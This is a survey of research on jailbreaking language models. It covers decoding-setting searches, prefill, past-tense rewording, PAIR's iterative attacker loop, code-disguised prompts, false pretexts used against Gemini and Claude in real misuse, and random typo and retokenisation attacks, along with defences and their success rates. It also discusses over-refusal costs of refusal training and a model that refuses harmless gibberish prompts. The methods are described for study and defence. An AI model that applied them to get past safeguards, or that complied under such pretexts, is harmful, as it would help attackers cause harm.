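Changing the decoding settings made a much bigger difference than changing the search method. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found a jailbreak for 24.2% of requests under the default top-p setting and for more than 90% under top-k, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that when a model assigns a very high probability to refusing, top-p removes nearly every alternative, while top-k keeps a fixed number of them, however unlikely they are.

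The 90% discovery rate measures how often BOA's search found a harmful reply. A customer who set top-k to 5 wouldn't necessarily get harmful replies that often, because BOA searches for rare paths and an ordinary call mostly follows common ones. The rate therefore gives little indication of how many calls an attacker would need. The threshold ε compares the probability of one exact text with that of another, and both may be astronomically small. Many different texts can also count as a jailbreak for the same request, and their probabilities add up. Lin and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they describe an ε of 10⁻⁴ as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations.

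The threshold also affects the result. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found jailbreaks for 12.5% of requests when it accepted only responses at least as likely as a typical one, and for 31.3% when it also accepted responses up to a hundred million times less likely.

Huang and colleagues suggested that safety training may overfit to the default decoding settings. Lin and colleagues see support for this in 30 of the 128 requests, for which BOA found no jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B under the default settings but found one under every alternative they tried. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, under the default settings, BOA ran out of time on 69.5% of requests and finished searching without finding a jailbreak on only about eight. The search was therefore probably incomplete for most of the 30. Some overfitting is still plausible, but a longer search could shrink the number.

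Lin and colleagues also tested prompts from existing attacks. With greedy decoding, which many papers use, prompts that TAP had written for Qwen 3 succeeded on 13.3% of requests. When BOA searched over the possible replies to the same prompts, the figure rose to 46.9%. For prompts built with a variant of GCG against Llama 3.1, it rose from 25.0% to 39.1%. A paper that reports only greedy results can therefore make an attack look much weaker than it would be against a service that samples its replies. On Qwen 3, resampling replies to the unaltered requests succeeded on 14.1% of them, about the same rate as TAP's prompts with greedy decoding.

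Training can prevent many of these jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues also tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely even when its internal activations are disturbed. BOA's success rate against this model was zero under the default settings and only 2.3% with a top-k of 5. This kind of training reduces the risk from users who change the settings, at least for requests without jailbreak wording.

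### Temperature can help or hurt an attack

A higher temperature helps the attacker when the model is unlikely to comply, as in the worked example and in Chouldechova and colleagues' test at temperature 2.0. But a good jailbreak prompt may already have made "Sure" the most likely opening. If "Sure" has a probability of 80% and the other three tokens share the rest, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling at a higher temperature makes refusals more likely. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search is designed to raise the probability of "Sure", so a low temperature works better once the search has succeeded. Very high temperatures can also make the answer incoherent.

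The effect therefore depends on the attack, as the limited recent evidence also suggests. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* is mainly a study of system prompts. It tested fixed prompts from three attacks and changed only the system prompt, using five short personality descriptions. The main tests used seven open models at temperature 0. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate above that of the ordinary model. The system prompts still made a difference when the temperature varied, but the pattern varied by attack. Vega and colleagues likewise found that random augmentation sometimes increases an attacker's success even when the temperature has changed.

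The system prompt could greatly change an attack's success rate. With prompts from Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack, one system-prompt personality raised the rate on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. With AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts using a genetic algorithm, a personality lowered the rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. Neither personality was written to affect safety, and harmful requests sent without an attack failed under every personality tested. An attacker who can write the system prompt may therefore gain more from changing it than from changing the temperature, although these are small open models and the newest dates from 2024.

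### Providers can withdraw these controls

Anthropic has gradually reduced its customers' control over how Claude generates text. Anthropic's *Release notes* and its migration guides record the main steps.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Customers can set temperature or top-p, but not both |
| September and October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | The same restriction |
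| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No prefilled replies |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Only the default temperature, top-p and top-k |
| May and June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | The same restriction on all three settings |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | The same restriction, and no prefilled replies |

A search over decoding settings cannot even start on Opus 4.7 or later models, because Anthropic's API rejects any request that changes them.

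Losing prefill probably hinders an attacker more than losing control of temperature. In the worked example, a temperature of 2 gives a compliant opening 21% of the time. An attacker with prefill can write "Sure, here is" as the start of the reply and get one every time, without a search like GCG's. The opening matters because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite as their reason for treating the first 20 tokens differently.

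Prefill had many legitimate uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a 2025 guide for developers, suggested it for getting output in a particular format, skipping introductory text and keeping the model in character. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* adds that developers had used prefill to steer around unnecessary refusals, which works the same way as the attack. Anthropic says it dropped prefill because models now follow instructions well enough that most uses no longer need it. It also tells developers that Claude has become better at judging when to refuse.

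Anthropic's migration guide gives no reason for the change to temperature, top-p and top-k. It recommends guiding the model through prompts instead, and notes that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Anthropic doesn't cite security for either change, so neither is good evidence of a deliberate defence against jailbreaks, even though both make some attacks harder.

The restrictions also don't cover every available model. In late 2026, Anthropic's prompting guide still listed Claude Haiku 4.5 among the current models. It accepts prefilled replies and, according to Anthropic's migration guide for that generation, either temperature or top-p. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not accept prefill, but a November 2026 release note about watermarking implies that it still accepts custom sampling settings. An attacker who needs these controls can choose an older model but will get a less capable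 answer.

Removing prefill does not stop customers from writing other parts of the conversation. According to Anthropic's prompting guide, developers can still add assistant messages elsewhere, so an attacker can invent earlier turns in which the model appears to have cooperated. Customers can still write the system prompt, and since Claude Opus 4.8 they have also been able to add system messages partway through a conversation.

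Other routes to the same model may handle the settings differently. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, accepts requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k on Opus 4.7 but silently ignores those settings. A researcher who tested Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter and reported results "at temperature 0" would have tested the default settings, and a comparison of several temperatures would show only random variation.

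Google appears to have kept at least some of these settings for longer. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to an independent software library, includes an example that sends a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.9 to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is weak evidence, because the model may not use the settings it receives. A threat model that relies on decoding settings therefore has to name the model and the service, and someone has to check that changing the settings changes the output.

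### Resampling at the default settings

An attacker who can't change the settings can still resend the same request. Claude's default temperature is 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and Anthropic set the default top-p to 0.99 in May 2025. In the worked example, all four openings remain possible under these settings, and the chance of a compliant one stays at 6%. Fixing the temperature at 1 prevents the attacker from raising it to 2, which would help them, but it also rules out greedy decoding, which would have prevented the compliant openings. Developers also can't lower the temperature to make a chatbot more predictable.

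Lin and colleagues' resampling results are the closest guide to what such an attacker might achieve, because the method needs only repeated calls and a way to recognise success. At default settings, resampling produced at least one harmful answer for 3.9% to 32.0% of requests on seven of the eight models, and for 91.4% on the weakly protected Vicuna. It found nearly everything that BOA found on Gemma 3 but about half on Llama 3.1 8B, where BOA's more elaborate search found replies that an attacker with ordinary API access would have been less likely to see.

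These figures may not carry over to the strongest closed models. The open models in the study are smaller, and the resampling baseline could draw as many tokens as a ten-minute GPU search, which might mean many suspicious calls from one account. Models such as Claude Fable 5.2 can also reason at length before they reply, so each new call can produce different reasoning as well as a different opening. It is unclear whether this makes an attack more or less likely to succeed by chance.

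Resampling is also weak against a provider that screens prompts. The prompt is the same on every call, so a classifier that blocks it once will probably block it again. The attacker then has to change the prompt.

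## Rewording the request

The simplest way to change a prompt is to ask for the same thing in other words. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a very small rewording, turning harmful requests into questions about how people did something in the past. The attack works through an ordinary chat window, and a person could do the rewording by hand.

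### The past-tense attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 requests from JailbreakBench, covering ten categories of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap and fairly weak model even then, wrote the past-tense versions from a short instruction with three examples. Each request got up to 20 attempts and counted as a success if any of them produced a harmful reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the target model both ran at temperature 1, and each attempt used a new rewording and a new reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not use the target's replies when rewording again. GPT-4 was the main judge, with Llama 3 70B and a simple rule-based judge as checks.

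In the table below, R2D2 is an open model trained to resist GCG. The two o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

| Target | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
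| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |

Rewording and repeated attempts together raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%. The rewording accounted for most of the increase, since a single past-tense attempt already succeeded 57% of the time. With 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on all 50 requests that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used for their random search on GPT-4o. It needed neither token probabilities nor a hand-written template.

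R2D2 was trained against GCG's gibberish suffixes, yet it was the model in the table most vulnerable to requests reworded in the past tense. According to the Llama judge, past-tense rewording only matched GCG's transferred suffixes on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on the newer GPT-4o it succeeded on 65% of requests, compared with 1% for the suffixes.

The exact figures depend heavily on the judge. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Llama judge counted fewer than half as many successes as the GPT-4 judge. Some disagreement is natural, because a reply to a historical question can describe what happened without telling the reader how to repeat it. Allowing 20 attempts per request also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counted 3% of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, 46% of requests would show a false success within 20 attempts. On GPT-4o, though, all three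 judges put the success rate at 65% or higher.

For most models, the attack almost always succeeded on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It did worse on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because those requests contain conspicuous words that trigger a refusal in any tense. It also struggled with very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. The past tense therefore suits an attacker who wants general know-how better than one who wants a specific piece of writing.

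### Why the tense matters

To see whether the past tense was special, Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with questions about the future. On every model, these succeeded more often than direct requests but less often than past-tense questions, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet they succeeded only 5% of the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. The refusal training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

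Developers can't include every phrasing of every harmful request in refusal training, so they train on examples and rely on the model to refuse similar requests. Earlier studies found that models trained to refuse in English also tend to refuse in other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents a sentence and its translation in much the same way internally but has to represent past and present differently, so refusals don't carry over from one tense to the other. They didn't measure those representations, so this remains a hypothesis. Training for helpfulness may also play a part, since most questions about history are innocent and deserve a full answer.

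According to summaries of its reasoning, o1 often identified a past-tense request as potentially harmful but answered anyway because the question was historical. OpenAI also ran a filter on prompts to the o1 models, which blocked 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones, even though Andriushchenko and Flammarion had not tried to evade it. The o1 models' answers were often less useful to an attacker, such as general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself.

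### Training against the past tense

Training a model to refuse past-tense versions of harmful requests defends against this attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a short refusal, and then tested it on the other 50 requests. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training data, and to zero when they made up 5%.

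Adding refusals to the mix also increased wrongful refusals, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured on 100 borderline but harmless requests about the same topics. The original model refused 3% of these. The rate rose to 6% when refusals made up 2% of the mix, 22% at 5%, 32% at 10% and 61% at 30%. The two largest shares gave no further protection and made the model less useful. A developer choosing among these versions has to accept either a 24% success rate for the attack or a 22% rate of wrongful refusals, although the researchers expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

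The new refusals carried over to new requests, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the fine-tuned models only on direct and past-tense wording. The refusals may not carry over to other wording, even the future tense, since the original refusal training had failed to generalise to rephrased requests. The researchers also point to screening the model's output as an alternative, which seems easier than anticipating every possible input.

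### Retests on later models

A year later, OpenAI (2025) tested past-tense requests on newer models, in an exercise where it and Anthropic tested each other's systems. It put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks but were most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted the past tense better and failed mainly on encoded text, a few rare languages and some combinations of attacks. The past tense worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI reported no separate percentages for past-tense requests. Both companies had relaxed some safeguards outside the model for the exercise, so the results apply to the models rather than the services customers used.

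OpenAI's examples show how hard such replies are to judge. When asked about past tactics for promoting racism, both Claude models outlined segregation laws and propaganda as a school textbook might. o4-mini, asked how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors, described ways of forging records that a dishonest owner could still use. After checking many replies by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude 4 models and its own reasoning models. The automated grader had often marked polite redirections as failures.

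### PAIR and the use of feedback

The past-tense attack ignores what the target replies, except to check for success. PAIR, which *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* introduced in 2023, uses each reply to write the next prompt:

1. An attacker model receives the harmful goal and a strategy: role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. It writes a prompt.
2. The target answers the prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts.
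3. A judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, assesses what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

The standard version runs 30 of these conversations side by side for up to three rounds each, which caps the attack at 90 queries per request.

PAIR needs no special access, because the attacker model and the target can both be ordinary API services. Like GCG, it searches using feedback, but it relies on a judge's verdict and the wording of the target's refusal instead of an exact loss. PAIR falls between the past-tense attack and the optimisation-based attacks in both method and effort. It requires a second model and a judge, but a successful run on Vicuna took about half a minute and cost around three cents.

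The feedback may matter less than PAIR's design suggests. In tests on Vicuna, PAIR was most likely to succeed in the first or second round, and a first-round success uses no feedback. Very long conversations tended to get stuck in a loop. Much of PAIR's strength therefore seems to come from trying many different rewordings, which is why its developers chose 30 short conversations over a few long ones.

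The table gives PAIR's results on 100 requests. The last column also includes the queries used on failed requests, assuming each used all 90.

| Target | Success rate | Queries per successful request | Queries per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | about 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | about 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | about 120 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | about 121 |
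| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

The "twenty queries" in the title holds for Vicuna and for the three requests that worked on Claude Instant. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which requests will work also uses queries on the ones that fail, and against a well-trained model these failures account for nearly all the queries.

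PAIR's success also depends on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, it succeeded on 88% of requests with the open model Mixtral as the attacker but on only 69% with GPT-3.5, possibly because GPT-3.5's safety training made it less likely to generate attacks. Role-play was by far the most effective strategy and could account for 82 of the 88 successes.

### Prompt-level attacks in 2026 tests

PAIR's results on newer models vary widely. In *CodeMimicry*, Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) compared PAIR with nine other existing attacks and with their own method, which asks the target model to complete an unfinished program. The older attack CodeChameleon also hides the request in code. The table shows success rates on the six closed models they tested.

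| Target | PAIR | ReNeLLM | CodeChameleon | CodeMimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 50% | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 chat | 18% | 4% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 2% | 70% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 38% | 98% | 100% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "safety generalization lag". Models have become very good at code, they argue, while safety training still relies mostly on natural language. Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave the same kind of explanation for the past tense, though for a different gap. The lag can't fully explain the pattern, because CodeMimicry's prompts also told the target model not to refuse. Without that instruction, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 90% to 32%.

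The comparison may also be unfair to PAIR. Liang and colleagues report that CodeMimicry averaged 1.51 queries, 0.36 times PAIR's number, so PAIR averaged only about four. That suggests a much smaller search than PAIR's original limit of 90 queries allowed.

*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found PAIR far more effective. It tested up to ten attacks, including the past tense, on 16 models with 630 questions about 76 types of crime. A judge model scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5. PAIR and TAP, the tree-based attack, brought the GPT and Gemini models to average scores of at least 4.5 in all four broad categories of crime, except for one score of 4.2. These averages are not success rates, and the questions cover crimes such as embezzlement that earlier benchmarks left out and that models may refuse less often. The models are also older; OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, is among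 the newest. On the Gemini models, five persuasion techniques with no feedback did nearly as well as PAIR, which again suggests that wording matters more than refinement.

The most recent of these tests, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), sent five kinds of fixed prompt to seven small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters), once each. Presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical got an at least partly harmful answer 53.4% of the time, compared with 7.7% for direct requests. Disguising the text, for example with a cipher, worked 62.3% of the time. Role-play, PAIR's best strategy in 2023, worked 14.0% of the time. OpenAI's 2025 test likewise found that older prompts telling the model to play an unrestricted character had mostly stopped working.

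Niloy and Rahaman's figures are probably too high. Their judge rated only 2.6% of all replies as fully harmful, and a non-expert who checked some of them by hand found much lower harm rates. Their second, rule-based judge gave a 40.8% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 18.4% from the main judge. The rule-based judge missed dozens of refusals because they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones.

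*ADVERSA* (2026) covers newer closed models but ran only five conversations with each. The attacker model got a harmful answer from Claude Opus 4.6 in two of them, and from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each. It succeeded against both Claude and Gemini in the first round by presenting the same request as academic research. GPT-5.2 refused at first and complied after the attacker reframed the request. This was the only one of the four successes that depended on feedback. The sample is much too small to rank the models, and Gemini faced fewer attacks because the attacker model refused to write three of the prompts meant for it.

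An attacker can also spread the request over several turns. *Automating Deception* (2025) reports that including the earlier conversation raised the success rate of requests about illegal activities from 0.7% to 33.5% on GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 0.2%, even though the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest closed target for PAIR in Liang and colleagues' tests. A model's resistance to one kind of rewording does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

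### False pretexts in real misuse

People who misuse these models outside research also reword their requests, usually by lying about who they are. In November 2025, Google reported that hackers had posed as cybersecurity researchers, or as students in capture-the-flag competitions, where participants break into practice systems for points. According to Google, one hacker asked its Gemini model to find vulnerabilities on a system that had already been broken into, and Gemini declined to give details. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, got useful help, and kept using the pretext for several weeks. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* adds that the hacker had links to China and opened later prompts with the same claim.

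This is PAIR's loop with a person in place of the attacker model. One success was enough for weeks of use. Providers can't easily block the pretext because real students and researchers ask similar questions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes two examples from a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. The operator used Claude to score a radio station's staff, partly on political grounds. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Anthropic doesn't make clear how much of the original aim this switch achieved.

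Other attackers have made refusals less risky for themselves. For a month, one hacktivist used only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

Threat reports like these are good evidence that a pretext has worked at least once on a live service. They can't provide a success rate, because the providers don't report how many people tried the same pretext and failed. They also cover only detected misuse. Anthropic based one analysis on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which leaves out anyone whose pretext avoided suspicion. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as notable rather than typical. It found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train another. Stronger safeguards may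 explain this, or other misuse may have gone unnoticed.

Each provider also sees mainly its own service. All of the cases in Anthropic (2025) involved Claude, though the company thought they probably reflected wider patterns. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is broader because it combines evidence from Gemini with break-in investigations by Mandiant, Google's security firm. Such investigations can uncover attackers whose prompts raised no alarm, but they may reveal little about what the attackers typed.

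Many accounts of AI misuse don't explain how attackers got past the model's refusals. Anthropic describes in detail how a Russian espionage group used AI for malware, phishing and stolen mailboxes, but doesn't say whether Claude refused any of this work or how the group got around a refusal. Some of the individual tasks may have looked like ordinary programming and needed no jailbreak.

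## Random typos with no feedback

Past-tense rewording, PAIR and false pretexts all need a person or a model to write a plausible new version of the request. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega and colleagues tested an attack that needs no rewriting. The attacker, a "monkey" with few resources and no particular skill, makes 25 copies of a harmful request, adds random typos or other random characters to each, and sends them all.

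### What the attacker needs

The attacker has black-box access and chooses each of the 25 changes independently, so the reply to one copy has no influence on the next. Unlike PAIR, this attacker can send all 25 copies at once. The attack needs no surrogate, second model or score to optimise. Someone only has to look through the replies afterwards for one that answers the request.

Vega and colleagues compare random augmentation with three other simple attacks according to what each one assumes.

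| Attack | What the provider must allow | What the attacker must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the decoding configuration | Custom temperature, top-k or top-p | Settings to try |
| Rewording, such as into the past tense | Ordinary prompts | A second model, or the time to reword by hand |
| Prefilling | Writing the first words of the reply | A suitable opening |
| Random augmentation | Ordinary prompts | A few lines of code |

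Anthropic's newest models don't allow custom decoding settings or prefilling, but a provider can't stop its customers from putting typos in their prompts. Random typos have a smaller advantage over rewording, since a cheap model or a person can reword a request too. But someone first has to think of which rewording to use, such as putting the request in the past tense.

### How the test worked

Vega and colleagues tested 17 models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2, on 450 requests from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of requests that a model might be expected to refuse. They compared two kinds of random augmentation. The first inserts a string of random characters, for example at the end, and leaves the request intact. The second changes individual characters within the request, so that "bake some bread" might become "bqke some brad".

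Most of the tests used greedy decoding, so any new answer must come from the change in the prompt. On a service that samples its replies, the fair comparison is with 25 calls using the original wording.

As in the past-tense study, repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The researchers therefore counted a request as a success only if the share of its replies that the judge marked as compliant exceeded a threshold γ:

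(number of replies marked compliant) / 25 > γ.

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary ASR@25. To choose the threshold, they compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 1,220 items.

If a request is sent 25 times and one reply marked compliant is enough for success, a judge's mistakes can make a refused request count as a success. When the judge wrongly marks 3% of refusals as compliant and its errors are independent, a request that the model refuses every time has a 53% chance of counting as a success. Requiring at least three marked replies cuts that chance to about 4%. Errors on near-identical prompts probably aren't independent, so it is better to set the threshold from human labels than from this calculation.

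The three-reply threshold misses some successful attacks, because a real attacker needs only one good answer. If each typo-ridden copy has a 4% chance of getting one, the attacker succeeds on 64% of requests within 25 tries, but the threshold would count only 8% as successes, even with a perfect judge. The reported gains may therefore understate what a patient attacker could get, at least for requests that the models rarely answer.

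### What the typos achieved

On open models with safety training, random augmentation raised the success rate by about 11 to 21 percentage points. Character-level edits worked better than inserted strings. Larger models tended to be safer than smaller ones from the same family, and heavier quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory) tended to make a model less safe, though neither pattern held everywhere. Quantisation matters for closed models too, since customers usually can't tell how heavily the provider has quantised the model.

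GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, complied with 34.9% of the unaltered requests. The most effective augmentation raised that by 9.3 percentage points, or about 42 more requests out of 450. This is equal to roughly one in seven of the requests GPT-4o had refused.

A baseline of 34.9% looks alarming next to the 1% that GPT-4o scored on JailbreakBench's direct requests in the past-tense study. The difference is mostly in the requests. Xie and colleagues deliberately included topics on which developers disagree, such as legal advice, political campaigning and advice about adult content. Nearly all models give legal advice. GPT-4o mostly answered the questions about adult content as well, which OpenAI's published rules allowed from May 2024, but it refused every request for sexually explicit writing. In Xie and colleagues' own tests GPT-4o complied with 30% of requests, and 27 of the 56 models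 fell between 20% and 50%. (The current version of the benchmark has 440 requests in 44 categories, slightly fewer than the version used for the typo study.)

So a high baseline on this benchmark partly reflects policy. We can also learn little about the most dangerous requests from the overall gain, because typos that get a model to give advice on a borderline topic count as much as typos that get it to help with a violent crime.

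Xie and colleagues had also tried misspellings, as one of 20 ways to rewrite each request, with one attempt per request. Misspelling added 12 points on Gemma 7B, 8 on Llama 3 8B and 5 on GPT-4o, and changed the other five models' results by between −2 and +2 points. On GPT-4o, rewriting the requests with misrepresentation, one of five persuasion techniques, added 65 points, and the other four added between 52 and 61. A single persuasive rewrite therefore did far more than 25 sets of typos, whose main advantage is that they require little of the attacker. However, the judge for these tests was imperfect, and persuasive prompts can draw replies that look helpful but aren't.

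### An apparent defence that refused too much

R2D2, the open model trained to resist GCG's suffixes, was one of the 17 models. Vega and colleagues also gave it harmless prompts with random suffixes, and it refused those too. Its training seems to have taught it, at least in part, to refuse any prompt that contains gibberish. That would also explain why it did so badly against past-tense requests, which contain none.

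Refusing gibberish may rarely affect ordinary users, since few of them end a question with random characters. But a researcher who tests only harmful prompts can mistake these refusals for better recognition of harm. Any test of a defence against random noise should add the same noise to harmless prompts too.

### The tokenisation explanation

Language models read text as tokens, and most tokenisers keep common words whole. One wrong letter can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. The model can often still work out the word because its training text contained many misspelled and broken-up words. But its refusal training probably used clean prompts, so it may understand the request and still fail to refuse it. This would explain why character-level edits work better than inserted strings, which leave most of the request's own tokens unchanged.

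In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) tested this explanation on five families of open models. They scanned 30,000 examples from three public datasets used for safety training and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. They then used an optimiser to break up the words most closely tied to safety. This removed the opening refusal on 80–100% of previously refused requests, and 48% of those changes led to a harmful answer. Targeted edits showed that the safety-related words were the ones that mattered.

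A random attacker doesn't know which words trigger the refusal, but making 25 attempts partly compensates for that. Take a request of 60 characters in which one seven-letter word triggers the refusal. Three random edits hit that word about 32% of the time, so around eight of the 25 copies will damage it. Li and colleagues' figures show that damaging the word is often not enough to get a harmful answer, even though their optimiser chose its edits far more carefully than a random attacker would.

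Typos change both the spelling and the tokens, so an attack with typos can't show which change is responsible for its effect. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, separated the two by splitting the same prompt text into different tokens. They worked mainly with OLMo 2 7B, a small open model. To test what information about the prompt remained in the model's internal activations, they trained two simple classifiers on them. One, the "refusal probe", distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other identified the topic of a harmful prompt.

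| How the prompt was split | Unsafe responses | Refusal probe accuracy | Topic probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokens | 0% | 100% | 76% |
| Random split | 22.8% | 60% | 57% |
| Split chosen by an adversarial search | 40% | 32% | 59% |

The unsafe responses in the middle row come from splits that added 21 to 40 tokens, while the probes used random splits as deep as those the search found.

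Random splitting alone was enough to produce unsafe answers, which strongly supports the tokenisation explanation. It also lowered the accuracy of both probes, so it affected the model's understanding as well as its refusal. The search weakened the refusal signal further without doing more harm to the topic signal. When Wolf and colleagues added the refusal signal back into the model's activations, the model refused 79% of the prompts that had previously got past it. This shows that the model could still refuse, but the broken-up prompts had failed to trigger a refusal.

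A later experiment used actual typos, with eight random character substitutions per prompt, and OLMo's rate of unsafe answers rose from zero to 19.5%. Decoding was greedy, and the requests were plainly harmful, so the borderline topics in SORRY-Bench can't explain the increase.

An attacker with ordinary API access can rarely choose the tokens directly. Wolf and colleagues note that their retokenisation attack needs an open model or an API that accepts token numbers instead of text. Typos give a text-only attacker a cruder way to change the tokenisation, but they may also make the answer worse. On harmless prompts with typos, the answers' word overlap fell by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with different words isn't necessarily worse, but with enough typos the model will start to misread the question.

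### Cleaning up the prompt

Vega and colleagues suggest, but do not test, three defences that change the prompt before the model reads it: correcting typos, paraphrasing, and retokenising. Later papers give some idea of how well each would work, though mostly from experiments with other aims.

Typos are hard to correct automatically. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a corrector that replaces each suspicious word with the most common dictionary word within two edits. It restored 67% of the corrupted words. The paper excluded two more drastic repairs, which rewrite every suspicious word, from its final tests because the detector wrongly flagged words 22–25% of the time. The tests used maths problems and yes-or-no questions, so they don't measure protection against jailbreaks.

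Fixing two-thirds of the typos helps an ordinary user, but it may not help much against an attacker who makes 25 attempts. In the 60-character example, a corrector with that success rate would leave the crucial word broken in about 10% of copies, giving a 94% chance of at least one such copy among the 25. The model might still refuse that copy. A language model would probably correct typos better than a dictionary does, but it would require an extra call for every prompt.

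Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, studied typos in Korean, which builds each written syllable from smaller letters called jamo. A typo inside a syllable can produce a different valid character, and existing correction tools don't reliably fix these errors. Detecting them may be easier, since a simple classifier that read the model's activations recognised corrupted prompts well, even with kinds of typo it had not seen in training. But innocent users make typos too, so a provider couldn't simply block every flagged prompt.

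Paraphrasing looks more promising against this attack. A model that rewrites the request in clean language removes the typos, so the target sees something close to the original request, which it was trained to refuse. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that SAGE, a published defence that rewrites requests, held up against each of the paper's attacks when they were used one at a time. But rewriting every prompt takes a lot of compute and could spoil legitimate prompts in which the exact characters matter, such as code.

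Retokenisation, which splits the prompt in a random new way to disrupt a prepared attack, could backfire. It is a reasonable defence against a GCG suffix, which may depend on exact tokens. But in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, random splits produced unsafe answers to prompts that the model had always refused in their standard form. Their splits were deep, and a milder version might do less damage. Even so, a provider that retokenised prompts for a model not trained to handle it might weaken the model's refusals even when no attacker is involved.

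### Training and screening

The alternative is to train the model on broken-up prompts. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo to respond to randomly split prompts as the original model had responded to the standard versions. The training included no typos, yet it cut the rate of unsafe answers to prompts with eight substitutions from 19.5% to 1% or less. Typos and unusual splits therefore seem to exploit much the same weakness. The training had to include harmful prompts, because a model trained only on harmless ones gave unsafe answers 26.5% of the time, more often than the original.

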